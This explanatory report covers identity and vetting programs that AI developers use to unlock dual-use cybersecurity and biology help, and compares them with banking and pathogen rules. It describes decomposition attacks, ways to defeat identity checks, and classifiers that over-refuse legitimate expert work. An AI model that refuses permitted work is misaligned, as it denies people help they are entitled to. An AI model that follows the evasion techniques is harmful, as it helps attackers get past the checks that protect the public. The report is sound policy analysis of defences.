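# Know-your-customer checks for frontier AI models and the record of such checks in banking and biology

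## What know-your-customer checks are and why AI developers use them

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business takes, before and during service, to establish who a customer is and what risk that customer poses. Banks have run these checks for decades because the law requires it, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens undergo a similar procedure. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, adopted the practice in earnest in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted access programs that give vetted customers help, mainly with cybersecurity work, that the companies' models refuse to give other people.

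### The same request from two people

AI developers need to vet users because some requests are dual-use, meaning that they can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose depending on who makes them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". This request could come from a programmer who wants to repair the flaws or a thief who wants to use them to break in. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Vaccine designers need to know this, but so would anyone trying to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. An attacker can also split an openly harmful project into a series of such questions, each of which looks ordinary. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

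Developers usually guard against misuse with a safeguard classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely requests and answers are to be harmful and blocks those above a threshold. A classifier that has only the text must give identical requests from a defender and an attacker the same score, so it blocks both or neither. Asking users to explain themselves in the chat helps little, since an attacker can falsely claim to test a hospital's defenses for a living. Wybitul's central argument for access controls is that users can easily fabricate context in their messages, while an identity check or an institutional affiliation is harder to fake.

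Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, show why it can be hard to judge a request without knowing who sent it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and aims to allow benign ones, such as debugging or installing patches. The other two classes are low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, and high-risk dual use, which includes writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points). Many security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Because the classifier could not determine this, the company chose to block the whole class until it had better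 ways to limit access to people it knew to be safe. It also added a "safety margin", which blocks a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

Such caution hinders specialists most. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early classifier wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge benchmark and 26 percent of those in a set written at expert level. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the figures are best treated as historical. But while a better classifier can assess the chemistry more accurately, it still can't identify the person asking.

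Vetting supplies that missing fact from outside the conversation. The developer checks the customer once, approves the account for a category of work, and allows requests in that category for that account only. Some uses stay blocked for nearly everyone. Under an earlier version of its cyber rules, Anthropic let customers apply to unblock high-risk dual uses, but that application could not unblock prohibited uses.

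Wybitul argues that offering verification is a strict improvement wherever the model would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can accept the refusal, as before, or go through verification and get an answer. This is true for users, but it is true for safety only if verification keeps attackers out, because each attacker who passes gains exactly what the classifier used to withhold. Stopping decomposition attacks would also require developers to demand verification for things the model now answers freely, which would make honest users worse off. Wybitul estimated from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. That average somewhat understates the burden, since those queries presumably come from a small group of biologists and students who would face the requirement repeatedly.

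### The stages of a check

Banking has the most explicit account of what a check involves. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 10 (FATF 2012) lists the customer due diligence measures that countries should require of their banks. A bank verifies the customer's identity from reliable, independent sources. If the customer is a company, the bank identifies the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank also learns what the account is for and keeps comparing transactions with what it knows about the customer. A bank that cannot do these things must refuse or close the account and should consider reporting the customer to the authorities. US rules follow the same outline, as described in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final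 Rule* by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers them.

Carried over to AI, the work falls into five stages:

1. Identify: establish that the customer exists and is the person or organization they claim to be.
2. Assess: judge whether they can be trusted and whether their purpose is legitimate.
3. Authorize: decide which capabilities to unlock, and tie them to a credential, such as a passkey or an API key, that proves to the system that a user is approved.
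4. Monitor: watch whether the use fits the purpose.
5. Withdraw: narrow or end the access when it does not, and report the customer where that is warranted.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in October 2026, included all five in outline. Applicants give identifying details, describe their security work and attest to their security controls. Anthropic assigns a tier of access, retains data to look for misuse, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw that access.

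The later stages depend on the earlier ones, because monitoring compares a customer's behavior with expectations set during the assessment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, suggests that a developer collect a statement of intended use and then check over time whether the user's queries match it. Without that statement, a developer would find it hard to interpret a thousand requests about one company's firewall.

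The term "know-your-customer" also covers a related proposal to check AI developers, whereas trusted access programs check AI users. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, explains that cloud companies could check the developers who rent their chips, so that governments learn who is training powerful models.

### Three older regimes

In banking, private firms check their customers under state supervision. According to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records. Later laws made money laundering a federal crime and introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a bank must file when it suspects a customer of crime. The Patriot Act of 2001 strengthened customer identification and required due diligence procedures.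 A rule that banks had to follow from May 2018 added checks on beneficial owners, the people behind corporate customers. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines them as each individual who owns 25 percent or more of a company, plus one person who runs it. Internationally, FATF has set standards since 1990. More than 180 countries have endorsed them, and FATF last amended them in June 2026.

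Under the select agent program, the US government does the vetting. Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a government list. Under a 1996 law, a laboratory had to register only if it wanted to transfer them, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations implements the act's requirements for possession and use as well as transfer, according to eCFR's *§ 73.2 Purpose and scope*. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program together and phased in its rules during 2003, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2023). Only registered laboratories may hold the agents, and everyone with access to them must first pass a security risk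 assessment, in which the FBI checks them against databases.

Oversight of dual-use research focuses more on the experiment than on the person. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The US government issued its first policy for overseeing such work in 2012, and the policy applies as a condition of federal research funding, not under its own statute. The scientist's own institution does much of the checking. Many universities have Institutional Review Entities, committees to which researchers must submit their protocols for approval. Shah and colleagues point to these committees as a model for how an AI developer might review a customer's intended use.

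Access to an AI model fits none of these patterns well. It is closest to banking in scale, with millions of customers whom the provider never meets. But authorities can freeze money and sometimes recover it, while nobody can take back an exploit once a model has written it, and the customer can copy it for free. Select agents are kept in freezers in guarded buildings, whereas a model's user may be anywhere and can double the number of people with access by sharing a password. A research committee reads a protocol before the work begins and can take weeks to review it. A model answers in seconds, often in the middle of a project that nobody wrote down in advance. AI developers do have the advantage that they can read every request and answer, unless they have agreed not to keep the data. A bank sees payments without the conversation around them, and a review committee sees little of the daily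 work in the lab.

### From staged release to verified users

Developers restricted access to their models long before they checked users' identities. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for disinformation. It published the model in steps and shared it early with chosen partners, a practice that a commentary from RUSI, the London defense institute, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, treats as the precedent for today's access tiers. From 2020 OpenAI offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an API, which let customers use the model while it stayed on the company's servers. At first only a small group had access. This arrangement made customer checks possible, because a developer that keeps the model can tell its users apart and cut one off. But as Shah and colleagues observe, shutting most people out of a model withholds its harmless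 abilities along with the dangerous ones. By contrast, the consumer chatbots that followed from late 2022 asked users for little more than an email address or a phone number.

Identity checks became part of controlling access to AI models in 2025. In March, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed KYC to give users such as virologists access to capabilities that models should deny to the public. In April, OpenAI introduced organization verification, which required businesses using its API to present a government identity document before accessing some of its most advanced models. In May, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards to keep its models from helping with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, but it exempted some users from the new classifiers. It vetted these users by hand, considering their organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security.

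In cybersecurity, developers turned these exceptions into standing programs. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, and announced in April that it was extending the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions, after security partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) names "strong KYC and identity verification" as the method, on the grounds that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Anthropic began more narrowly that spring, giving its Mythos model to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off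 all foreign nationals from its two newest models, regardless of what it knew about individual customers. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and later restored service. By October it was offering three tiers of access to applicants.

### Whom the checks have to stop

How well vetting works depends on who is trying to get past it. An opportunist acts alone, with little money or preparation, and perhaps on impulse. Requiring identification may be enough to deter such a person, because it attaches a name to the request. It also makes a ban harder to evade. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a banned user must get past the identity check again before making another attempt, whereas without the check a new email address would be enough. This argument is based on incentives, not a measured effect, but it is plausible for opportunists.

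Criminal groups can treat the check as a business expense. They can buy stolen identities or set up a company with a respectable website, and they adapt to the rules. Bank customers who wanted to avoid the $10,000 report learned to split their cash into smaller sums, and Congress later made the splitting itself a crime. Decomposition attacks on AI models similarly split a harmful task into requests that look harmless. A valid document proves little about such groups, so the check depends more on assessing what the customer does and who is behind it.

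States are even harder to screen, because a government can issue genuine passports and run genuine firms. They may also not need a trusted access program at all. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and its own software built around it. A state can also pressure a customer who applied in good faith, and Anthropic's program lists the risk of compelled access as one reason to reject an organization.

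Banks, laboratories and AI developers all use the term "insider threat" for the danger posed by someone who has already passed the checks. This person may be a qualified researcher who meant harm from the start, a researcher whose loyalties or circumstances changed after approval, or an employee who lends a colleague a login. Stricter initial checks do little against this threat, because the insider's identity, training and employer are all real. A developer can still limit how much access any one approval gives. It also has to notice when the person's use of the model changes, and act before the person gets what they want.

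## The verification programs AI developers run today

Anthropic and OpenAI divide their cybersecurity programs into tiers to limit what one approval can unlock. The lower tiers are for people who defend and repair systems, and the higher ones are for professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this approach "selective access" and pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Both companies rewrote their rules during 2026, and this section describes the late autumn versions.

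### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started with two separate programs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos, the company's most capable family of models for cybersecurity, starting on April 7. According to IT-Online, Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. The original Cyber Verification Program was open to more applicants but loosened safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models. Wider access to Mythos had to wait for stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built them.

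On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged the two programs into one with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that every tier includes the company's most capable models, including Mythos, but that the tiers differ in which requests the safeguards allow. Customers outside the program use models with safeguards that "block most cyber work", although they can still review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts.

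Sebastian van de Meer, a German blogger who looks for security flaws and reports them to the owners, ran into the default safeguards in September. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) writes that a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and a weaker model took over, though he had not been planning anything offensive. The classifier examines everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it. Van de Meer applied to the program the same day, when it still had only one level of access. He showed a government photo ID, filled in a form about his work and offered his blog and public profiles as evidence. He thought Anthropic was right to have the block.

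The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Anthropic accepts organizations and individuals, including bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which leaves little time for investigation. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes eligible researchers as having a record of reported vulnerabilities, but the application instructions do not require individuals to have one.

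Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organizations can apply, and they can give access to at most 75 people. An in-house team must document its employer's security program, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that its members do this work, through professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

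Specialized Access is capped at 25 users and is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time for reviews. Its published rules do not specify which agency takes part or whether the government can veto an applicant. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. Running a grid does not by itself qualify a power company, and Anthropic expects most such companies to need only Defense Access. On October 8, it launched a separate program for them, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, on-site engineers and threat research (Anthropic, 2026).

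In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and election interference, as well as any request with stated malicious intent. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about dangerous pathogens is blocked like any other user. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data and, by default, must allow human review of what the automated monitoring flags. Organizations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's most capable models can use the program without retention, but only for internal work.

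Anthropic is also phasing out API keys in the program. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use it. Defense Access currently allows keys that expire within seven days, but it will allow none from December 15, 2026. Members will then also need phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, a sign-in method that a fake login page cannot capture. The two higher tiers already require administrators to turn API keys off. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's software proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a short-lived token.

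Approval covers work on the member's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A member that wants to serve clients needs a second approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts two arrangements. In a managed service, the member's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. In a constrained product, clients use defensive software built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model.

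Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes direct access to the model as the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. Someone who receives only a suggested patch can't ask for an exploit. This reasoning seems right, and sharing only the model's results lets many organizations benefit without the provider having to vet each of their employees. But a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the provider still has to know that the client owns the code.

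### From application to first use

Consider a penetration testing firm with 20 employees, 15 of them testers, that uses Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for API customers, and wants Red Team Access. Anthropic requires either a Console account or a Claude Enterprise plan for this access. On the cheaper Team plan, the firm could get only Defense Access.

1. One of the firm's two Console administrators signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal from a company email address and chooses business verification. She enters the firm's legal name, address and registration number. She also shows her own passport and may have to take a live selfie.

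2. She supplies evidence that the firm does this work. One item is enough if it comes from a short list, which includes a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability, full membership in the incident response association FIRST, and an accreditation such as CREST. A firm with none of these must instead have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs two certified testers and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

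3. She attests that the firm has the required security controls. These are phishing-resistant sign-in, weekly replacement of API keys, accounts on the company's domain, devices under its control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. She describes the team's work, accepts the terms and submits the application, which she can no longer edit.

4. The firm waits two weeks or longer. If it already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier in the meantime. If Anthropic turns it down, it can apply again after seven days.

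5. Once approved, the firm still cannot use its new access for clients, who are its whole business. The administrator registers penetration testing as a managed service. She explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. This review takes about a week.

6. She creates a separate workspace in Console, adds the 15 testers and turns API keys off. She can add only people on the team named in the application. Administrators count toward the cap, so the firm uses 17 of its 75 seats. She then switches the program on for that workspace, because approval alone does not activate it.

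Claude's safeguards should now allow a tester's request for a working exploit against a flaw in a client's web portal, though Anthropic warns that they may still block some legitimate work. The tier does not cover testing a power grid's control systems, even at the operator's request.

The process takes about three weeks even if both reviews meet their target times. It gives Anthropic good evidence that the firm exists and tests systems for a living, but it doesn't include asking the client whether it agreed to a particular test. The managed service approval covers the service as a whole, so Anthropic relies on the firm to have permission for each job.

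### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. The program at first relied on automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to go through further authentication, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By mid-April, large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and security companies such as CrowdStrike had joined. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it also gave government testing institutes in the United States and Britain access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

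Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organizations and reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development, and only organizations can apply. Red members also get GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialized for security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and OpenAI verifies an organization's security setup before the organization can use it. API requests to this model must come from approved network addresses.

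OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic about giving its strongest models to the lower tier. With Blue access, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards, and members who want fewer refusals have to use another model, such as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic gives Mythos to Defense Access members and relies on its classifiers to keep them to defensive tasks. OpenAI's arrangement limits how much help a wrongly approved Blue member can get if the classifiers fail, but honest defenders in this tier cannot use the best general model for work that its safeguards block.

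OpenAI requires individuals applying for access to secure their accounts before they start the identity check. They need a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They must also register a physical security key, a small device that holds a passkey that can't be copied off it. People who already had individual access had until October 1, 2026, to meet the security requirements, according to OpenAI. A member who later turns off Advanced Account Security can lose approval and must verify their identity again and reapply.

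For an organization, an administrator submits one application that covers both the API and OpenAI's own apps. OpenAI may ask about the organization's cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do and other evidence of trustworthiness, but OpenAI describes this evidence only in general terms. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for chosen users or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, each user then has to switch it on. Most of a member's ordinary work can therefore continue under the standard safeguards.

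The 20-person testing firm would apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI limits the program to internal use and forbids members to pass access on to their customers or build it into customer-facing products. It refers members to a separate partner program for services that face outside users. But members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization, so the firm's staff could apparently test a client's network without the second approval that Anthropic requires.

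### Restricted access in biology

OpenAI offers two kinds of vetted access for biology. One reduces restrictions on its general-purpose models, and the other gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life science research. At launch, OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to Lab Manager's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind to Accelerate Research and Drug Discovery*. OpenAI has since allowed heads of laboratories at US universities to apply on their lab's behalf.

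OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of GPT-Rosalind. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, so it seems to accept less scrutiny before approval in return for more afterwards. Whether this is wise depends on how quickly monitoring catches misuse, because in biology one correct answer may be enough to do damage.

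At least two people handle an institution's application. Any member with authority to represent the organization can apply, verify the organization and describe the intended research. A verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms and authorize activation. One lab's approval does not extend to other researchers at the same university. OpenAI permits only internal work by authorized staff.

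For general-purpose models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply. Their research must also fit their institution's mission. This simple test would catch a shell company with no plausible reason to study viruses, but not an insider.

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a program that resembles a research grant, on May 29, 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI sponsors access for developers of tools against pandemics and biological attacks. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program that is open to qualified applicants worldwide and also gives selected US government and allied partners, such as Lawrence Livermore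 National Laboratory, access to GPT-Rosalind. Applicants describe their team, plans, budget, security controls and how they will share the results. Unsuccessful applicants will not get detailed feedback, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Because OpenAI also judges the value of each project, it may reject applicants it considers safe.

Anthropic also verifies scientists, but it does so to make Claude easier for labs to get and pay for. *Expanding support for scientists* describes a team plan that laboratories can get once Anthropic has verified that the applicant is a principal investigator (the scientist who leads the lab) at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists on the plan still face limits on what they can ask.

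### Google and the cloud companies

Anthropic decides who joins its program, even when customers buy access to Claude through Google, Amazon or Microsoft's cloud services. These customers link their cloud accounts to the Verification Portal and go through Anthropic's review. However, Amazon Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so for now only organizations with a retention exemption can use the program there.

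It is less clear how Google vets users of its own Gemini models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan proposed collecting statements of intended use and comparing them with users' queries, but this does not show that Google runs such checks.

### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

Anthropic also asks for identification from some customers who have not applied to any program. According to the company's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may see the request when trying to use certain capabilities, during a routine "platform integrity" check, or because of other safety and compliance measures. The company does not list the capabilities or describe the behavior that prompts a check. This vagueness makes the triggers harder to avoid, but ordinary users also can't tell why the request appeared.

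An outside company, Persona, carries out Anthropic's identity check. The user photographs a passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona does not accept photocopies, digital licenses or student cards. It stores the images on its own systems, where Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data. Users whose photographs are blurry or whose documents have expired can try again, and they can contact Anthropic if they run out of attempts.

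Passing this check does not unlock offensive cybersecurity work, because it establishes only who the person is. An account that passes can still be banned later for breaking the rules. OpenAI's organization verification also does not approve any particular kind of security work.

### What developers verify and what customers attest

Developers have more evidence that customers meet some conditions of these programs than others. They check some conditions against a document or public register and enforce others through software. Anthropic's Console, for example, keeps a workspace inactive until the administrator has fixed its settings. The rest are attestations, in which the customer declares that something is true and the developer accepts the statement unless it decides to investigate.

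| Program | Who may apply | What it unlocks | What the developer checks or enforces | What the customer attests or agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of flaws | Identity or business registration; expiry of API keys | Multi-factor sign-in; weekly key replacement |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations; up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Business registration; applicant's identity; record of security work; API keys off; number of users | Phishing-resistant sign-in; company-controlled devices; network limits; background checks |
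| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations; up to 25 users | Testing of critical infrastructure | Authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government; API keys off; number of users | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | Adults on a paid plan | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | Identity; account security; physical security key | Work only on systems they may test |
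| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, exploit development, specialized models | Organization's eligibility; security setup for GPT-6 Cyber | Work only on systems they may test; no access for clients |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organizations and US university labs | Specialized biology models | Organization or lab; intended use | Internal use by authorized staff |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | Biology work on general-purpose models | Identity; affiliation; authority to apply; fit with the institution's mission | Controls on insider risk; background checks "where appropriate"; notice of incidents within 24 hours |

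OpenAI's security key requirement is an example of a strong check. When the user registers the key, the key sends signed information about its model, which lets OpenAI confirm that it is an approved kind of hardware. Engineers call this signed message an attestation too, but OpenAI can test it, so a person who falsely claimed to own such a key would fail the check immediately.

Anthropic lists "background checks" among the controls for its two higher tiers but doesn't specify what they should look for or how recent they should be, so there is no fixed standard for judging whether a company's claim to have done them is false. One company might search court records in every country where an employee has lived, another might telephone a former employer, and both could attest in good faith that they had done background checks.

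OpenAI's biology terms are more detailed. The customer warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, reviews who has access, and has named a person to watch for insider threats. OpenAI can treat false information in the application as a breach of contract, end access without a refund, and hold the customer liable for claims that result from violations. These penalties give a pharmaceutical company a strong reason to be truthful, but a front company set up for a single attack has little to lose from a lawsuit.

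Developers check least on individuals within customer organizations, where the danger from insiders is greatest. Anthropic verifies the organization and the person who applies on its behalf, but the organization's administrator chooses who else gets access and is responsible for ensuring that they meet the requirements. OpenAI may also verify an enterprise as a whole without checking each employee's identity. This delegation is practical because an employer knows its staff better than an AI company does, but it means the developer may know very little about the person using the model.

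The US government's June order to cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models exposed this gap. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The restrictions lasted until the Commerce Department gave permission to reactivate the models, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on July 1 in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

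### Published figures

The program rules of Anthropic and OpenAI don't include totals for applicants, approvals, refusals or removals. The closest figure to a membership count is the roughly 200 organizations invited into Glasswing, which joined before the October revision. In April, OpenAI announced that it intended its program to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Some members announce their own approval, as the software company ArmorCode did in a statement carried by SecurityBrief US, but these announcements leave out the applicants Anthropic refused.

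OpenAI has acknowledged one group of removals. After finding a technical error in its verification process, it withdrew access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. OpenAI said the mistake was its own but did not disclose how many accounts lost access or what the error had let through. The episode shows that a failure in the checking software can go unnoticed until after approval, even when applicants have done nothing wrong.

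Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some partners. The figure is good evidence that vetted defenders used their access, but it does not measure how well the vetting keeps attackers out. Refusal totals would need careful interpretation too, because OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Unless the companies publish their reasons for refusal, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers are catching impostors or mainly turning away small firms with little documentation.

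## Establishing who the customer is

When an AI developer asks for a passport and a live selfie, it is checking whether the named person exists and whether the applicant is that person. This is called identity proofing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets requirements for it in SP 800-63-4, a standard for federal agencies. AI developers don't have to follow the standard, but it explains how a remote check works and how often each step may go wrong.

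### From document to approved account

The applicant first photographs an identity document. The software has to capture the photo live so that it can distinguish a physical card from an edited image file. It then tests whether the card is authentic, for example by examining security features such as holograms and comparing the machine-readable strip with the printed text. Some documents also carry data that the issuer has signed cryptographically. Checking that signature is a much stronger test, because a forger who copies the card's appearance still can't produce the signature.

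The applicant then takes a selfie. One program checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, not a mask or a screen, and another compares the face with the portrait on the document. The provider also looks up the applicant's name, date of birth and a government identifier, such as a license number, in a reliable database, which can catch a well-made card for a person who does not exist. Finally, the provider sends a notice to an address it has confirmed, so that a victim of identity theft can find out and object.

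NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set a maximum error rate for each automated step. Document software may accept up to 10 percent of forgeries and reject up to 10 percent of genuine documents. The camera check must let through fewer than 7 percent of attempts to use an imitation of someone else's face. The face comparison may match two different people at most once in 10,000 tries. Inspecting the document is therefore the weakest step, at least for cards without a digital signature.

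If the document check and the camera check failed independently, an impostor with a forged card would pass both in at most 0.7 percent of attempts. That assumption is optimistic. A forger who finds a method that works can reuse it, so the second success may take far less effort than the first.

### The three assurance levels

NIST groups its requirements into three identity assurance levels (IALs). NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* give the details.

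| Level | What the provider must do | Attacks that NIST intends the level to limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Validate one piece of identity evidence and confirm personal details with a reliable source; comparing faces is optional | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, use of stolen personal data |
| IAL2 | Collect two pieces of evidence, or one with a digital signature, and confirm that the applicant owns all of it | Large-scale and targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception |
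| IAL3 | Carry out the check on site with a trained agent, and keep a biometric sample such as a fingerprint | Advanced forgery, theft and deception; later denial by the person who enrolled |

No level rules out any attack completely. IAL1 makes it hard for a script to open thousands of accounts, but a thief who has both a victim's card and phone might pass, since the provider can confirm ownership by sending a code to the phone. IAL2 makes stolen documents harder to use, but it still lets the provider mail a code to the applicant's home instead of comparing faces, and NIST warns that relatives can intercept the code. Only IAL3 forces an attacker to appear at a place the provider controls. This is a serious deterrent, but a software company with customers around the world would struggle to offer it.

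Anthropic's identity check is stricter than IAL1 in one respect when it includes a selfie, because the selfie ties the document to a face. But one photographed document would not satisfy IAL2. A passport counts as the strongest kind of evidence only if the provider verifies its digital signature, which it cannot do from a photograph of the page. Anthropic does not say whether its contractor, Persona, collects other evidence in the background, such as a match against government records.

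### Forged, generated and borrowed identities

Some attackers alter or fabricate a document, some steal a real one, and others build a synthetic identity, which belongs to no real person. NIST gives the example of a fraudster who opens a credit card under an invented name to create a credit file. A later check against credit records could then wrongly confirm that this person exists.

Image generators have made the first of these methods cheaper. On November 13, 2024, FinCEN (2024) alerted banks to deepfakes, meaning realistic media made with AI. Banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, and many of these reports concerned fraudulent identity documents, according to RegReport's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media* (2024). Fraudsters used deepfakes to open accounts through which they could move money, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN alert fraud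 schemes using generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The increase in reports is evidence that criminals were trying this, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded. Banks report only the fakes they suspect, and they may have begun looking harder.

An attacker can bypass the camera and feed a generated video into the connection between the phone and the provider's server. NIST's 2025 standard requires providers to look for signs of this, such as a simulated camera, and to analyze every image for manipulation. Providers must also test their detectors on whatever forgeries are available. Image generators keep improving, however, so a good score on last year's fakes is a poor guide to how well a detector will catch this year's. NIST considers all remote identity proofing vulnerable in some way, including a live video call with a trained employee, and warns that the required defenses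 will not stop every attack.

Better detection of fakes doesn't stop a real person from selling or lending an identity. The passport is authentic, the live face matches it, and the database confirms every detail. Sometimes the lender is also a victim, as in NIST's example of a job seeker who hands identity documents to an attacker posing as an employer. Staff can learn to recognize signs of coercion, and the notice sent after enrollment may alert someone who was tricked, but neither helps when the lender is willing. IAL3 makes lending riskier because the lender has to appear in person and leave a biometric sample, which makes it hard to deny involvement later.

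### What a false account costs

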